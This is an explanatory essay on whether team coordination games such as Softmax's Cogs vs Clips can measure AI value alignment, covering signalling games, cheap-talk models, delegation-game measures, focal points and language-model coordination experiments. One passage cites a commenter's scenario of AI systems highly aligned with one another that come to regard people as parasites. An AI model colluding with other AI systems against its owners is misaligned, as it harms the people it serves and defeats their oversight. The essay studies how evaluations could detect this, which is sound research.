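# Do cooperative coordination games test value alignment or only convention-following?

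## Values, conventions and how a test could tell them apart

In a cooperative coordination game, players do well only if their actions fit together. Many of these are common-payoff games, in which all players receive the same score, so the rules give them no reason to want different outcomes. AI researchers use them to test whether a system can work with partners it has never met. Two popular choices are the card game Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards except their own, and the kitchen video game Overcooked. Some researchers also propose team games as tests of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people want. A good score might mean that the system has learned what its partner wants, or only that the two interpret each other's moves in the same way.

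### The Alignment League Benchmark

*The alignment league benchmark*, a web page by the independent research lab Softmax, states the stronger reading plainly. It presents a suite of games as a measure of how well an AI agent aligns with others, both people and machines. In the first game, Cogs vs Clips, agents called Cogs run a colony on an asteroid. They gather resources, manage energy and win back facilities from a hostile swarm, the Clips. No Cog can do this alone, and the team receives one collective score. The Cogs cannot talk and can communicate only through movement and a few emotes, such as a heart. Softmax says this restriction forces them to learn shared conventions, some before the match and some during it.

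Softmax's *CoGames*, the benchmark's software package, describes a version in which the Cogs capture and defend junctions on a map. At every time step, each agent earns reward in proportion to the territory controlled. Miners need Aligners to capture junctions, Aligners need the resources Miners bring in, and Scramblers clear enemy ground so that Aligners can advance.

Entrants submit a policy, the program that chooses an agent's moves. Softmax mixes policies from different entrants into teams at random, so a policy gets no credit for how well it plays with copies of itself. The main measure is "value over replacement policy", which is the average score of teams that include the candidate minus the average score of teams made up only of other policies in the pool. If teams averaged 46 points with the candidate and 40 without it, its value would be 6.

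Softmax described this as a beginning. In later games, agents would have to develop shared goals instead of working towards fixed ones, and then align around shared values. Human participants would also join.

As of late 2026, the benchmark no longer runs in that form. The package page *cogames* (2026) announces, in a release signed on 30 May, that the software has been retired and replaced by Coworld, and that the infrastructure behind the old commands no longer exists. Softmax's *Coworld*, in a release from November, offers hosted leagues and lobbies where people can play with agents. Cogs vs Clips is now one of 44 games on Softmax's *Division standings*, alongside StarCraft free-for-alls, Liar's Dice and negotiation games in which the players' interests partly conflict. None of the 44 descriptions sets out a test of shared values. Softmax's home page, *Train, eval, test, repeat*, advertises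 ranked leagues and still gives alignment as the lab's purpose, but does not name the Alignment League Benchmark. Anyone who infers alignment from a team score still relies on the idea behind the benchmark, whatever software they use.

### Which side of the pillar, and which room

Suppose two people are carrying a table through a hall with a pillar in it. Both must pass the pillar on the same side, or the table will hit it. Either side works equally well, as long as each person does what the other expects.

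The philosopher David Lewis based a theory on this kind of case in his book *Convention* (1969). He does not count every regularity as a convention. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, everyone eats and sleeps, and these are not conventions. The course notes *Defining convention* list six conditions from Lewis's later version of 1975, which the pillar example illustrates. Everyone in the household passes on the left. Everyone believes that the others do. Because the others pass on the left, each person has a reason to do the same, and each prefers that the rest keep doing it. Passing on the right would have worked just as well if everyone had done that. These facts are also common knowledge: everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. For testing AI systems, a shorter definition is enough. A convention is a regularity in behaviour that solves a coordination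 problem and that players follow because they expect the others to, though another regularity would have worked as well.

An agreement about how to pass the pillars doesn't settle which room the table goes to. If one carrier wants it in the study, a helper who steers it into the dining room has failed that partner, even if the two got through the hall smoothly. From here on, value alignment means acting to bring about what a partner wants, including when that differs from the score the system trained on. The definition includes those cases because a system that pursues the score and one that acts on what the partner wants can make the same moves as long as the partner wants exactly what the score rewards.

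Some people reject defining alignment by one partner's wishes. In a LessWrong discussion of Softmax's approach, *alignment first intelligence later*, one commenter counts an AI as aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Someone replying in Softmax's defence rejects obedience as a final aim because people's wishes and commands are flawed. The reply also rejects any fixed specification of goodness, on the grounds that every specification is a model that fails in circumstances far from those it fits. Softmax's mission statement, *Align to flourish*, calls alignment between individuals "a matter of shared fundamental goals". The two sides disagree about whose goals should count and whether anyone can write them down, but both define alignment in terms of an agent's goals, so we can ask of either definition whether a team score measures it.

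### Similar preferences and joint competence

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, worked out a way to keep the two things apart. In a delegation game, people hand their decisions to machines, which then play against or alongside one another. Every combination of moves has two sets of payoffs, one for what the machines pursue and one for what the people want. Their opening example has two self-driving cars, each choosing between the Autobahn and a beachfront road:

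| Car 1 | Car 2 | Payoffs to the cars | Payoffs to the passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn | Autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Autobahn | Beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beachfront | Autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront | Beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car scores more on the Autobahn whatever the other car does, so both take it and sit in traffic. The passengers get 2 and 3, when they could have had 4 and 6. Better teamwork between the cars would not reliably fix this, because the cars reach their best joint total of 8 when only one takes the Autobahn, whichever one it is. One of these splits gives the passengers 3 and 3 and the other gives them 4 and 6, but the cars' own payoffs don't favour the one the passengers would choose.

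The paper defines four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- *Individual alignment* compares a machine's preferences with those of its own passenger or owner. The calculation first rescales both payoff functions, since adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number changes the figures and leaves the preferences alone. It then takes the distance *d* between them and sets alignment at 1 − *d*/2. Identical preferences give 1 and opposite ones 0.
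- *Individual capability* is 1 − ε, where ε is the share of its attainable payoff that a machine throws away, given what the others are doing.
- *Collective alignment* compares the machines' preferences with one another, and equals 1 exactly when they are all the same.
- *Collective capability* asks how much better the group does than the worst equilibrium it could get stuck in, an equilibrium being an outcome that no player can improve on by changing its own move alone. For machines that make no individual mistakes, 0 means that they do no better than the worst equilibrium and 1 that they reach the best outcome available.

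Conventions belong under collective capability. Sourbut and colleagues start from the worst equilibrium so that the measure includes the loss when players with a common interest settle on a poor one. They also prove that the four measures are independent, meaning that whatever values three of them are fixed at, there is a game in which the fourth takes any chosen value.

By these definitions, the score in a common-payoff game does not measure alignment. The rules set collective alignment to 1 for every team, so differences between teams come from competence (and luck). Individual alignment also depends on people's payoffs, which are absent from a game played only among machines for one team score. The paper's bound on how much people can lose also separates alignment from competence. One term grows with the gap between each machine's preferences and its owner's, another grows with the machines'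 incompetence, and a remainder covers conflicts among the machines and differences in how much weight each party gets. Perfect teamwork removes the incompetence term but does not change the preference term.

The independence result concerns what is possible across all games. It does not show that competence and alignment vary independently in the systems people actually build. Perhaps practice at reading partners does make a system more responsive to what they want, but showing this would require a test in which the partner's wishes can vary.

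### Two checks

What a coordination game can test depends largely on who the agent's partner is. Self-play trains or tests an agent with copies of itself, which share all its habits. Cross-play pairs agents that trained separately. Zero-shot coordination means succeeding at the first meeting with a partner that trained separately by the same method, while ad hoc teamwork means working with unfamiliar partners of any origin, including people. Because human players are slow and expensive to recruit, researchers often substitute a human proxy, a program trained on records of human play.

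None of these terms refers to what the partner wants. A tester can swap partners repeatedly without changing the goal, and therefore needs two separate checks.

The *changed-convention check* keeps the partner's goal fixed and changes the convention. The new carrier also wants the table in the study, but comes from a household where people pass pillars on the right. The check tests whether the agent still gets the table there.

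The *changed-goal check* keeps the convention fixed and changes what the partner wants. The carrier still passes on the left and gives the usual nods and tugs, but these signals now point to the bedroom. The check tests whether the agent follows them.

| | Follows the partner's new goal | Keeps to the old goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds under a new convention** | Reads strangers and acts on what they want: evidence of value alignment, over the range of goals tried | A flexible teammate with a fixed aim, useful only to partners who share it |
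| **Fails under a new convention** | Acts on the partner's wishes, but can read them in only one code | Has a routine that works with familiar partners and a familiar task |

The changed-goal check must meet two conditions. The partner must be able to show the new goal through signals the agent already reads; otherwise the agent may fail only because it does not know the goal has changed. Following the new goal must also lower the agent's score under the old one, or an agent that pursues only the old score will pass by accident. Even when both conditions are met, the check may not reveal why an agent failed, because an agent that never noticed the change may behave the same way as one that noticed and carried on. A test can meet both conditions by giving the partner a hidden preference that the rules do not state and the agent must infer from the partner's behaviour or words, as in some versions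 of Overcooked. Assistance games, in which human and machine share a payoff that only the human knows at the start, build uncertainty about the goal into the rules.

### What a high score in Cogs vs Clips would show

The random teams in Cogs vs Clips serve as a changed-convention check. Teammates share a goal but come from different entrants and have different habits, so a policy that relies on a private convention should make mixed teams perform worse. Softmax provided commands for both conditions. "Scrimmage" ran one policy on every agent, and "pickup" ran it alongside policies from a pool. A large drop in performance from scrimmage to pickup would have been a good sign of a private convention.

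It is harder to judge how demanding the check was. Entrants worked from the same starter policies and tutorials, so their habits may have been similar. They also had to score above a threshold in a qualifying pool to reach the competition pool, which probably favoured policies that already fitted the prevailing style. The value-over-replacement figure also mixes adaptation with skill, because a Miner that gathers twice as fast helps almost any team even if it doesn't adapt to its teammates. Sourbut and colleagues make the general point that an observer who sees agents only together cannot tell how well each would do alone.

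This game cannot support the changed-goal check because it always rewards every Cog for territory. Softmax lists inferring teammates' goals among the skills the game demands, but those goals are immediate errands, to the mine or to the junction, that serve an end the whole team shares. If one teammate wanted a certain junction left neutral for its own reasons, the score would not reflect that, and a policy that captured the junction anyway would look like the better teammate. A high score therefore places a policy in the top row of the table but does not show which column it belongs in.

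Softmax has a serious answer, best put in *Red Button, Blue Button*, an essay by a member of the lab (Agarwal, 2026). Agarwal argues that aligning a system to any fixed set of preferences would be a mistake, because people's values change. A century ago, for example, many parents thought it obvious that good parenting included beatings. An aligned system has to keep track of shared aims as they change, and that takes social skill, which models are unlikely to learn from reading alone. Agarwal points out that models learned to code by reading code, but became far more reliable once they trained on tasks where a program either ran or did not. Games with real bargaining, reputation and repair of broken trust might similarly make models more reliable in dealing with others. A helper with good intentions also has to understand its partner, because it cannot get the table to the right room if it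 cannot tell which room the partner means.

This argument seems plausible as a case for building such games, but it is a weaker case for using the benchmark as a measure of alignment. If values change, a test of alignment has to change them, and Cogs vs Clips keeps them fixed. The coding analogy has the same limitation, because training on checkable feedback strengthens whatever the check rewards, and here the check is the team's territory.

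A group can also be well aligned internally but bad for those outside it. Agarwal concedes this, citing slavery and factory farming in human societies. A commenter in *alignment first intelligence later* describes the case that matters most for AI, in which systems bound to one another come to regard people as parasites. In delegation-game terms, such systems have high collective alignment with one another but low individual alignment with their owners. Scores from a team made up entirely of Cogs could not reveal this problem.

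The newer leagues include competitive games, in which players want different things. Working out another player's goal is therefore a real task, though the usual reward is for beating that player. Among the 44 games on Softmax's list, the closest to a changed-goal check may be Cogs Against Humanity, a party game in which one player judges each round which answer card is the funniest. Players take turns judging, so the taste to satisfy changes while the rules stay the same. A player that keeps winning is probably following other players' preferences as they vary, but it does so for points and never has to give anything up to please the judge.

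## The signalling game: two players who must agree on a code

A match of Cogs vs Clips is too complex for anyone to work out on paper what a good score implies about goals, but the signalling game that David Lewis introduced in *Convention* is small enough to write out in full. Lewis began with Paul Revere's lantern code, as *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) recounts. The sexton of the Old North Church in Boston could see whether the British army was coming by land or by sea, and Revere could not. The sexton was to hang one lantern for land and two for sea, and Revere would prepare the defences accordingly. Both men wanted to defeat the British and agreed about which preparations suited which route, so they only needed a code.

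*Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) gives the general form of the signalling game. Chance determines the state of the world. The sender sees the state and sends a signal that has no prior meaning. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has exactly one correct act, and both players score 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise, so this is a common-payoff game.

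With two states, two signals (A and B) and two acts, each player has four strategies. If the states are equally likely, the sixteen pairings average these scores:

| Sender | Receiver: A → act 1, B → act 2 | Receiver: A → act 2, B → act 1 | Receiver: always act 1 | Receiver: always act 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State 1 → A, state 2 → B** | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| **State 1 → B, state 2 → A** | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
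| **Always A** | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| **Always B** | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Only two pairings score 1. These are the perfect codes, which Lewis called signalling systems. In one, A stands for state 1 and B for state 2, and the other swaps them. Neither is better, because swapping A and B in both players' strategies leaves every state with the same act. Each player has a reason to follow a given code only if the other does too. Each perfect code is therefore a convention, and a player who abandons it alone lowers the score to ½ or 0.

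The table also includes failures that can last. If the sender always sends A and the receiver always chooses act 1, they average ½, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. The signals then give the receiver no information, even though the players' interests are identical.

### Strangers with perfect codes

With *n* states, *n* signals and *n* acts, there are *n*! (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1) perfect codes. That makes 2 for two states, 6 for three, and 3,628,800 for ten.

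Suppose that many pairs each settle on a perfect code, with every code equally likely, and then exchange partners. For any given state, the sender's signal is equally likely to stand for any of the *n* states in the new receiver's code, so the receiver chooses the correct act with probability 1/*n*. The expected score is therefore 1/*n*. With three states, for example, the new receiver might have any of six codes. One matches the sender's code on every signal and scores 1, three match it on a single signal and score ⅓, and two match it on none and score 0, so the average is ⅓.

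If the states are equally likely, a receiver who ignored the signals and always chose the same act would do just as well. So a perfect code gives no advantage, on average, at a first meeting with a stranger. This is the most severe form of the changed-convention check. All the players want the same outcome, so a tester who attributed the low scores to a clash of values would be wrong about every player.

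The result is so poor because it rests on two assumptions, that no code is more likely than another and that the strangers meet only once. Skyrms grants that natural salience may give some signals a head start, but deliberately studies the worst case, in which none have one. If the strangers meet again in the two-state game, a receiver who learns that its first act was wrong can reverse its reading of both signals and score 1 from then on, as long as the sender does not reverse the code at the same time.

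### One behaviour with two explanations

Now suppose an observer watches only the sender, who sends A in state 1 and B in state 2. The observer can't tell from these signals whether the sender wants the act to match the state, with act 1 in state 1 and act 2 in state 2. A sender who wants a match and expects the receiver to answer A with act 1 will send the same signals as a sender who wants a mismatch and expects the receiver to answer A with act 2.

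| What the sender wants | Expects A → act 1, B → act 2 | Expects A → act 2, B → act 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Act matches state** | Sends A in state 1, B in state 2 | Sends B in state 1, A in state 2 |
| **Act mismatches state** | Sends B in state 1, A in state 2 | Sends A in state 1, B in state 2 |

Changing only the goal or only the expected code reverses the signals, but changing both leaves them unchanged. The observer can therefore rule out two of the four combinations of goal and code, but the remaining two have different goals. More observations of the same kind won't help, since both produce the same signals every time.

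When acts have effects in the world, "mismatch" differs from matching in more than its labels. A sexton who secretly favoured the British, and who believed that Revere took one lantern to mean the sea, would have hung one lantern when the army set out by land, hoping to send the defenders to the shore. A loyal sexton would also have hung one lantern, so an observer in the street could not have told the two apart.

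Further evidence can separate the two explanations if it gets at the goal or the code independently:

- The tester can let the sender choose the act. No code then stands between the sender's goal and the outcome, and a sender who picks act 1 in state 1 presumably wants a match.
- The tester can fix the reading of the signals and make sure the sender knows it. If the receiver will certainly answer A with act 1, a sender who wants a match sends A in state 1, and one who wants a mismatch sends B.
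- The tester can show the sender what the receiver did. If the receiver answers A with act 1 in state 1, a sender who wanted that has no reason to change, while a sender who wanted the opposite has a reason to reverse the signals.

All of these assume that the sender understands the situation and chooses sensibly. A sender who disbelieved the announcement, or paid no attention to the results, would mislead the tester. This is an instance of the general result that behaviour alone does not determine preferences. Asking the sender is often the easiest way to get evidence, though the question and answer must use words whose meaning is not in doubt.

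The inference also works in the other direction, from a known goal to an unknown code. *How could we make a social robot?* describes an experiment by Misyak and colleagues in which boxes hold either a banana, which earns both players points, or a scorpion, which makes both lose many points. The sender knows what each box holds but, in the simplest version, can communicate only by placing one token on a box. The players have not agreed on a code, so a token might mean "open this" or "leave this alone". Both know that they both want bananas, so the receiver only has to work out the code. Because the experimenters settled the goal in advance, the task is a good test of reading a stranger's signals, but it cannot test whether the players care about each other's goals.

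An observer who watches both the sender and the receiver still can't tell whether their signals succeed without knowing the payoffs. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, discusses a pair in which the sender's signals distinguish the states perfectly, the receiver's acts follow the signals perfectly, and every act is wrong. These signals carry as much information as those of a perfect code, measured by how far each signal changes the probabilities of states and acts. Skyrms argues that identifying the failure here doesn't require knowing the players' intentions. Because the players have a common interest, transmission succeeds if the receiver acts just as it would have done on seeing the state directly.

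That is a good answer to Skyrms's question, but it depends on the payoffs. An observer who does not know the payoffs cannot tell a pair that wants matches and always fails from a pair that wants mismatches and always succeeds.

### Codes without shared understanding

Skyrms showed that players can arrive at a code without the rationality and the many beliefs about one another that Lewis's players have. In one learning model in *Signals*, the sender has an urn for each state, containing balls for signals A and B. The receiver has an urn for each signal, containing balls for acts 1 and 2. Each player draws a ball at random from the urn for the state or signal they observe, then sends the signal or performs the act it represents. After a success, each adds another ball of the same kind to that urn. Skyrms reports a proof that, with two equally likely states, this process converges to a perfect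 code with probability 1.

The urns don't represent the partner or what the partner wants. Each player repeats what has worked in the same circumstances. Natural selection can establish a code in a whole population in a similar way, because strategies that score above average become more common. In the two-state game with equally likely states, almost every starting mixture of strategies ends in one of the two codes. Planer and Godfrey-Smith order the processes that can stabilise a code by how much thinking they require, from biological evolution, through trial and error and the imitation of success, to rational choice. An observer who sees only the finished code cannot tell which process produced it.

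Players with a common interest can still communicate poorly. If state 2 occurs nine times in ten, a receiver who always chooses act 2 already scores 0.9. Skyrms reports that when one state is much more likely than the other, some populations settle into this habit and never develop a code. With three equally likely states, some get stuck using one signal for two of them, which leaves the score at ⅔. Poor communication is therefore weak evidence of conflicting goals, and because urn learning can produce good communication, that is weak evidence of concern for a partner.

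The changed-goal check illustrates this. Suppose the urn players have reached the code in which A means state 1, and the sender then comes to want mismatches. The sender still reports state 1 with A, and the receiver still draws act 1, so the act matches the state every time and the sender never gets the mismatch it wants. It would be unfair to blame the receiver, because both signals are already used to report the state and neither is free to show the new goal.

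Skyrms points out that the state the sender observes could also be something in its own mind, such as what it wants to communicate. Suppose state 1 is "the sender wants the table in the study" and state 2 is "the sender wants it in the bedroom". A receiver with a perfect code now takes the table to whichever room the sender wants, even when the sender's wish changes. The receiver is responding to what its partner wants, although there are only two possible wishes. But it scores a point each time it complies, so the game doesn't test whether it would still comply if doing so lowered its score.

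Signals about wishes may also leave out how strong those wishes are. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (2020) analyses players with private preferences who talk before they try to coordinate. In the equilibria it calls communication-proof, players never miscoordinate, and they choose the outcome they both prefer whenever there is one. They reveal which outcome they prefer, but not how strongly. When the carriers disagree about the room, one with a faint preference for the study sends the same message as one who needs the table there tonight. A test that counted only successful coordination would still give this pair a perfect score.

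### When the two want different things

So far both players have received the same score, but players' interests can also be partly misaligned. *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language* gives the examples of a job applicant who wants to seem a little better than the facts warrant and a hungry chick that may beg as though it were hungrier. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much communication is still possible when the sender wants to exaggerate.

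In the standard version of their model, the state is a number *m* between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The sender knows *m* and sends a message, which need not be true and has no direct effect on either player's payoff. The receiver then chooses a number *y*. The receiver wants *y* to equal *m*, while the sender wants it to equal *m* + *b*, where *b* is the sender's bias. Each player loses the square of the distance between *y* and the value that player wants.

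Exact reports cannot last, because the sender would add *b* to every report if the receiver believed them, and a receiver who expected that would subtract it again. A lasting code can use vague reports, such as "low", "middle" and "high", each covering a range of states. The receiver answers each message with the midpoint of its range. At the border between two ranges, the sender must be equally content with either message, or the border would shift. If the border is at *x*, the range below it has length *s* and the range above it has length *t*, the two midpoints are *x* − *s*/2 and *x* + *t*/2. The sender's preferred value, *x* + *b*, lies halfway between them only if *t* = *s* + 4*b*, so each range must be 4*b* longer than the one below it.

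If the lowest range has length *s*, then *p* ranges have a total length of *ps* + 2*p*(*p* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *s* has to be greater than zero, *p* distinguishable messages are possible only if

2*p*(*p* − 1)*b* < 1.

The largest whole number that satisfies this condition is

*N*(*b*) = ⌈−½ + ½√(1 + 2/*b*)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

With a bias of 1/20, the limit is three messages. They cover the states from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1, and the receiver answers with about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. A fourth message would need ranges with a total length of more than 1. With a bias of 1/4, a second message is impossible, because the upper range would have to be a full unit longer than the lower one. The receiver therefore learns nothing and chooses ½ whatever the sender says.

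With the smaller bias, the sender and receiver disagree about the best act in every state, but the messages still help both of them. The receiver's average squared error falls from 0.083 with no information to 0.016 with three messages, and the sender's average loss falls by the same amount. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, replaced the flawed original proof that such equilibria exist with a correct one. The formula gives only an upper limit, so players with a tiny bias, or none, can still end up in the equilibrium in which messages mean nothing.

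A single bias along a single line is a tidy form of disagreement. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, sampled much messier ones. Their games have three equally likely states, three signals and three acts, with each player's payoffs drawn at random from the whole numbers 0 to 99. To measure common interest, they looked at how each player ranks the acts in each state. Three acts make three pairs, and the players may rank each pair in the same order or in opposite orders. If *d* is the average number of pairs per state on which they disagree, common interest is

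*C* = 1 − *d*/3.

*C* is 1 if the two players' rankings are identical in every state and 0 if they are reversed in every state. If the players disagree about two pairs in the first state, none in the second and two in the third, *d* is 4/3 and *C* is about 0.56.

Godfrey-Smith and Martínez generated 1,500 games at each of the ten possible levels of *C* and used a program to search for equilibria in which the receiver's acts depend on the state. Since the receiver can learn about the state only from the signals, any such dependence shows that the signals carry information about it. The share of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with *C*. A few games had one even at *C* = 0. In an example built to show how this can happen, the acts carried 0.67 bits of information about the state, compared with 1.58 bits for a perfect code.

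Part of the explanation is that *C* is based only on the order of preferences. In one state of that example, the three acts give the sender and receiver payoffs of 6 and 0, 5 and 5, or 0 and 6. The players rank the acts in exactly opposite orders, but both do well from the middle act, so they have a reason to cooperate. Even with a stricter measure that partly accounts for this, communication still occurred in rare cases where the measure was zero. In a constant-sum game, where one player's gain always equals the other's loss, stable communication does seem impossible, though Planer and Godfrey-Smith knew of no proof. The sender could always deny the receiver any benefit by sending the same signal in every state.

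Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015), in *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, ran 15 million simulations of evolving populations of senders and receivers. Again communication became more frequent as *C* rose. At *C* = 0 it persisted in about 2 per cent of runs, but never settled into an equilibrium. Typically the receivers learned to exploit the signals, the senders changed the code to exploit the receivers' habits, and the cycle repeated. In the simplest version of this pattern, "they are taking turns to exploit each other". In one game the signals repeatedly reached the full 1.58 bits of a perfect code, even though the players had opposite rankings in every state.

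Communication at *C* = 0 disappeared altogether when the researchers added a little random mutation to the model. The same simulations also produced a more robust example of the reverse, in which players shared interests but did not communicate. In 165 of the 1,500 games with identical rankings, no run led to communication. In each of those 165 games, one act was best in every state, so the receiver could choose it without using the signal.

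*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* describes a laboratory experiment by Rubin and colleagues in which players with conflicting interests still developed partly informative signals.

### From good communication to shared goals

To infer shared goals from good communication, a tester must first show that the players communicate well. If this means only that acts vary reliably with states, a pair that gets every act wrong will qualify. If it means that the acts are good, the tester has already decided whose payoff makes them good. In Lewis's game, the designer made that decision by giving both players the same payoff.

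The argument also assumes that players with different goals could not have communicated so well, which is not true in general. In *Convention*, Lewis describes two players who want to meet at one of three places. The first player values meeting at the first place at 1.5, the second at 1.2 and the third at 1. The second player values them at 1, 1.2 and 1.5. Missing each other is worth at most 0.5 to either. Both have good reason to coordinate on any of the three places, so anyone who sees them meet at the first learns almost nothing about where the second player wanted to go.

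A weaker version of the claim does hold, and Crawford and Sobel's model makes it exact. If the sender uses three distinct messages at equilibrium, the bias must be below 1/12. If the sender uses ten, it must be below 1/180. An observer could therefore count messages and put a limit on how far apart the players' preferences are, provided the observer knew the general form of the payoffs and was confident that the players had reached an equilibrium. The bound also depends on the sender being free to mislead and willing to do so whenever it would benefit. Honest signals are evidence of similar interests only when a player with different interests would have sent other ones. In a common-payoff game nobody gains by misleading a partner, so informative signals there are not evidence of what the sender would do if its interests differed. A tester who wants to learn about goals from communication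 would do better with a game in which the sender can sometimes gain by deceiving.

Finally, the players must hold the shared goal themselves, not just have it set by the rules. The urn players share a payoff only while someone rewards them together, and their success gives no reason to expect that either would help the other under a different reward. Santos-Lang and Homan (2025), in *MAD Chairs*, raise a similar doubt about language models. Following Lewis, they treat each term of a language as a strategy in a coordination game. On this view, a fluent model has mastered very large-scale coordination, and its usefulness is little evidence that it has mastered anything else. That is probably too strong, since a model that has learned a language has also read a great deal about what people want, though it may not act on that knowledge.

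The game they propose as a test has more players than chairs, and a player wins a round only by choosing a chair that nobody else chose. They describe two stable ways to play. In one, the lowest-ranked players lose every time, and in the other, the players take turns losing. Both produce the same number of winners per round, and a newcomer who only learned the local pattern would fit into a group that plays either way, even one where the same players always lose.

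## Matching a stranger's choice without talking

Strangers in the signalling game do no better than chance, on average, when every code is equally likely. People who have to match each other's choices often do much better, because some options stand out. For *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not talk beforehand. Their most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. A focal point is an option that stands out to all players and so lets them match without communicating. It doesn't have to be better than the alternatives. Schelling wrote that "any key that is mutually recognised as the key becomes the key" (quoted in *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*).

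### Pick, guess and coordinate

When two people both go to Grand Central, they may have been trying to match, or they may both just like the station. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, developed a method for telling a person's own choice from a choice made in order to match. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, ran experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham with three instructions:

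- *Pick*: choose any option, without regard to anyone else.
- *Guess*: say what another participant picked.
- *Coordinate*: choose the same option as a partner who is also trying to match.

One Nottingham question offered a choice of champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. A participant who likes champagne best might pick it, guess that the other person picked money, and choose money when both are trying to match. The difference between the first and last answers shows how far people set aside their own choice to match.

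The guesses help explain how people find a focal point. According to cognitive hierarchy theory, some players simply pick what appeals to them, a second group predicts those picks and matches them, and a third predicts what the second will choose. Mehta and colleagues call an option's pull on the first group its primary salience and its pull on the second its secondary salience. If this theory is right, people trying to match should answer much as guessers do. According to the rival theory, team reasoning, each player looks for a rule that would work well if both followed it, such as "choose the odd one out". That rule can lead both players to an option that hardly anyone would pick or guess.

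Bardsley and colleagues found strong support for team reasoning in one experiment and for cognitive hierarchy theory in the other. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) give an example of each in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*. Dutch participants saw Mannheim listed with Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. Only 17 per cent guessed Mannheim, but 44 per cent chose it when trying to match, presumably because it was the only city that was not a capital. English participants saw Calais listed with Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome, and 51 per cent of guessers and 61 per cent of those trying to match chose Paris. Predicting Paris requires some idea of what appeals to other people, while settling on Mannheim only requires spotting a pattern in the list.

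People do not always use such a pattern, even when they can see it. Gneezy and Rottenstreich paid students in San Diego $5 for matching a partner's choice. When the options were James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64 per cent chose Tianjin. When the presidents were Abraham Lincoln and George Washington, only 22 per cent did, and the students matched about as often as if they had chosen at random. Yet 80 per cent of another group chose Tianjin from the same list when asked which option differed from the others. The famous names seem to have led players to predict one another's picks, which could not help them much because the two presidents were about equally popular.

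These experiments measure success with the coordination index, which is the probability that two people drawn at random from a group chose the same option. If *n* people answer and *n*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, the index is

CI = Σ *n*ⱼ(*n*ⱼ − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1).

The normalised index is the index multiplied by the number of options, so it averages 1 if people choose at random and equals the number of options if everyone agrees. Suppose ten people face the prize question, and six choose money, two champagne, one chocolate and one the trophy. The index is (6 × 5 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9), or about 0.36. With five options, the normalised index is about 1.8, compared with 5 if everyone had agreed.

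### Language models on the same questions

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave the 28 Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to more than 20 language models. They asked each model every question 90 times, shuffling the order of the options. The table shows normalised indices for people and for two families of models, averaged over the questions from each city. Each model column pools the answers of closely related models.

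| | | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam** | Pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| | Guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| | Coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| **Nottingham** | Pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| | Guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| | Coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models match or beat people almost everywhere, but this comparison overstates how well they coordinate. Their scores are already high under "pick", when they have no reason to match anyone, because repeated runs of one model, or of close relatives, tend to produce the same answer, and the index counts this as coordination. People change their answers much more than the models do in order to match. Between "pick" and "coordinate", people's index rises by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, compared with 0.22 and 0.29 for Llama and 0.15 in both cities for Qwen.

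Pooling answers within a family is close to self-play. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families, the models remained competitive with people in Amsterdam, but people did clearly better in Nottingham. Individual questions show what went wrong:

- Offered five times of the week, people trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night. The models split between two answers.
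- Offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people chose Florida by a large margin. The models tended to take whichever option came first in the shuffled list.
- In the prize question, people chose money and reached an index of 4.33. The models most often chose chocolate and reached 2.71.
- Among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to guess 2000. Many models chose 1979, the only prime number.

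Raising GPT-oss-120B's reasoning setting from low to medium to high did not consistently improve its performance and sometimes worsened it. The model often wrote long justifications that ended in an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option. Perhaps longer deliberation produces reasons for more options, which makes it harder for both players to settle on the same one.

Changing the prompt had more effect. In the "culture" version, the researchers told the model that it came from Nottingham (or Amsterdam), that its partner was a person from the same place, and that it should choose what the two of them would like to do or obtain. On the time-of-week question, the models then chose Saturday night nearly every time and scored 4.74. Across all the Amsterdam questions, Qwen's index for coordinating rose from 1.92 to 2.80. But the standard prompt had described the partner as another language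 model, so the gain may come partly from the switch to a human partner and not only from the cultural cue.

Models can reach a higher index among themselves without choosing more like people. A different prompt, which recommended choosing the option most unlike the others, led the models to choose Ontario, the only Canadian province among the American states. Their index of 2.86 was almost the same as the human 2.88, but a person choosing Florida and a model choosing Ontario would score nothing if paired.

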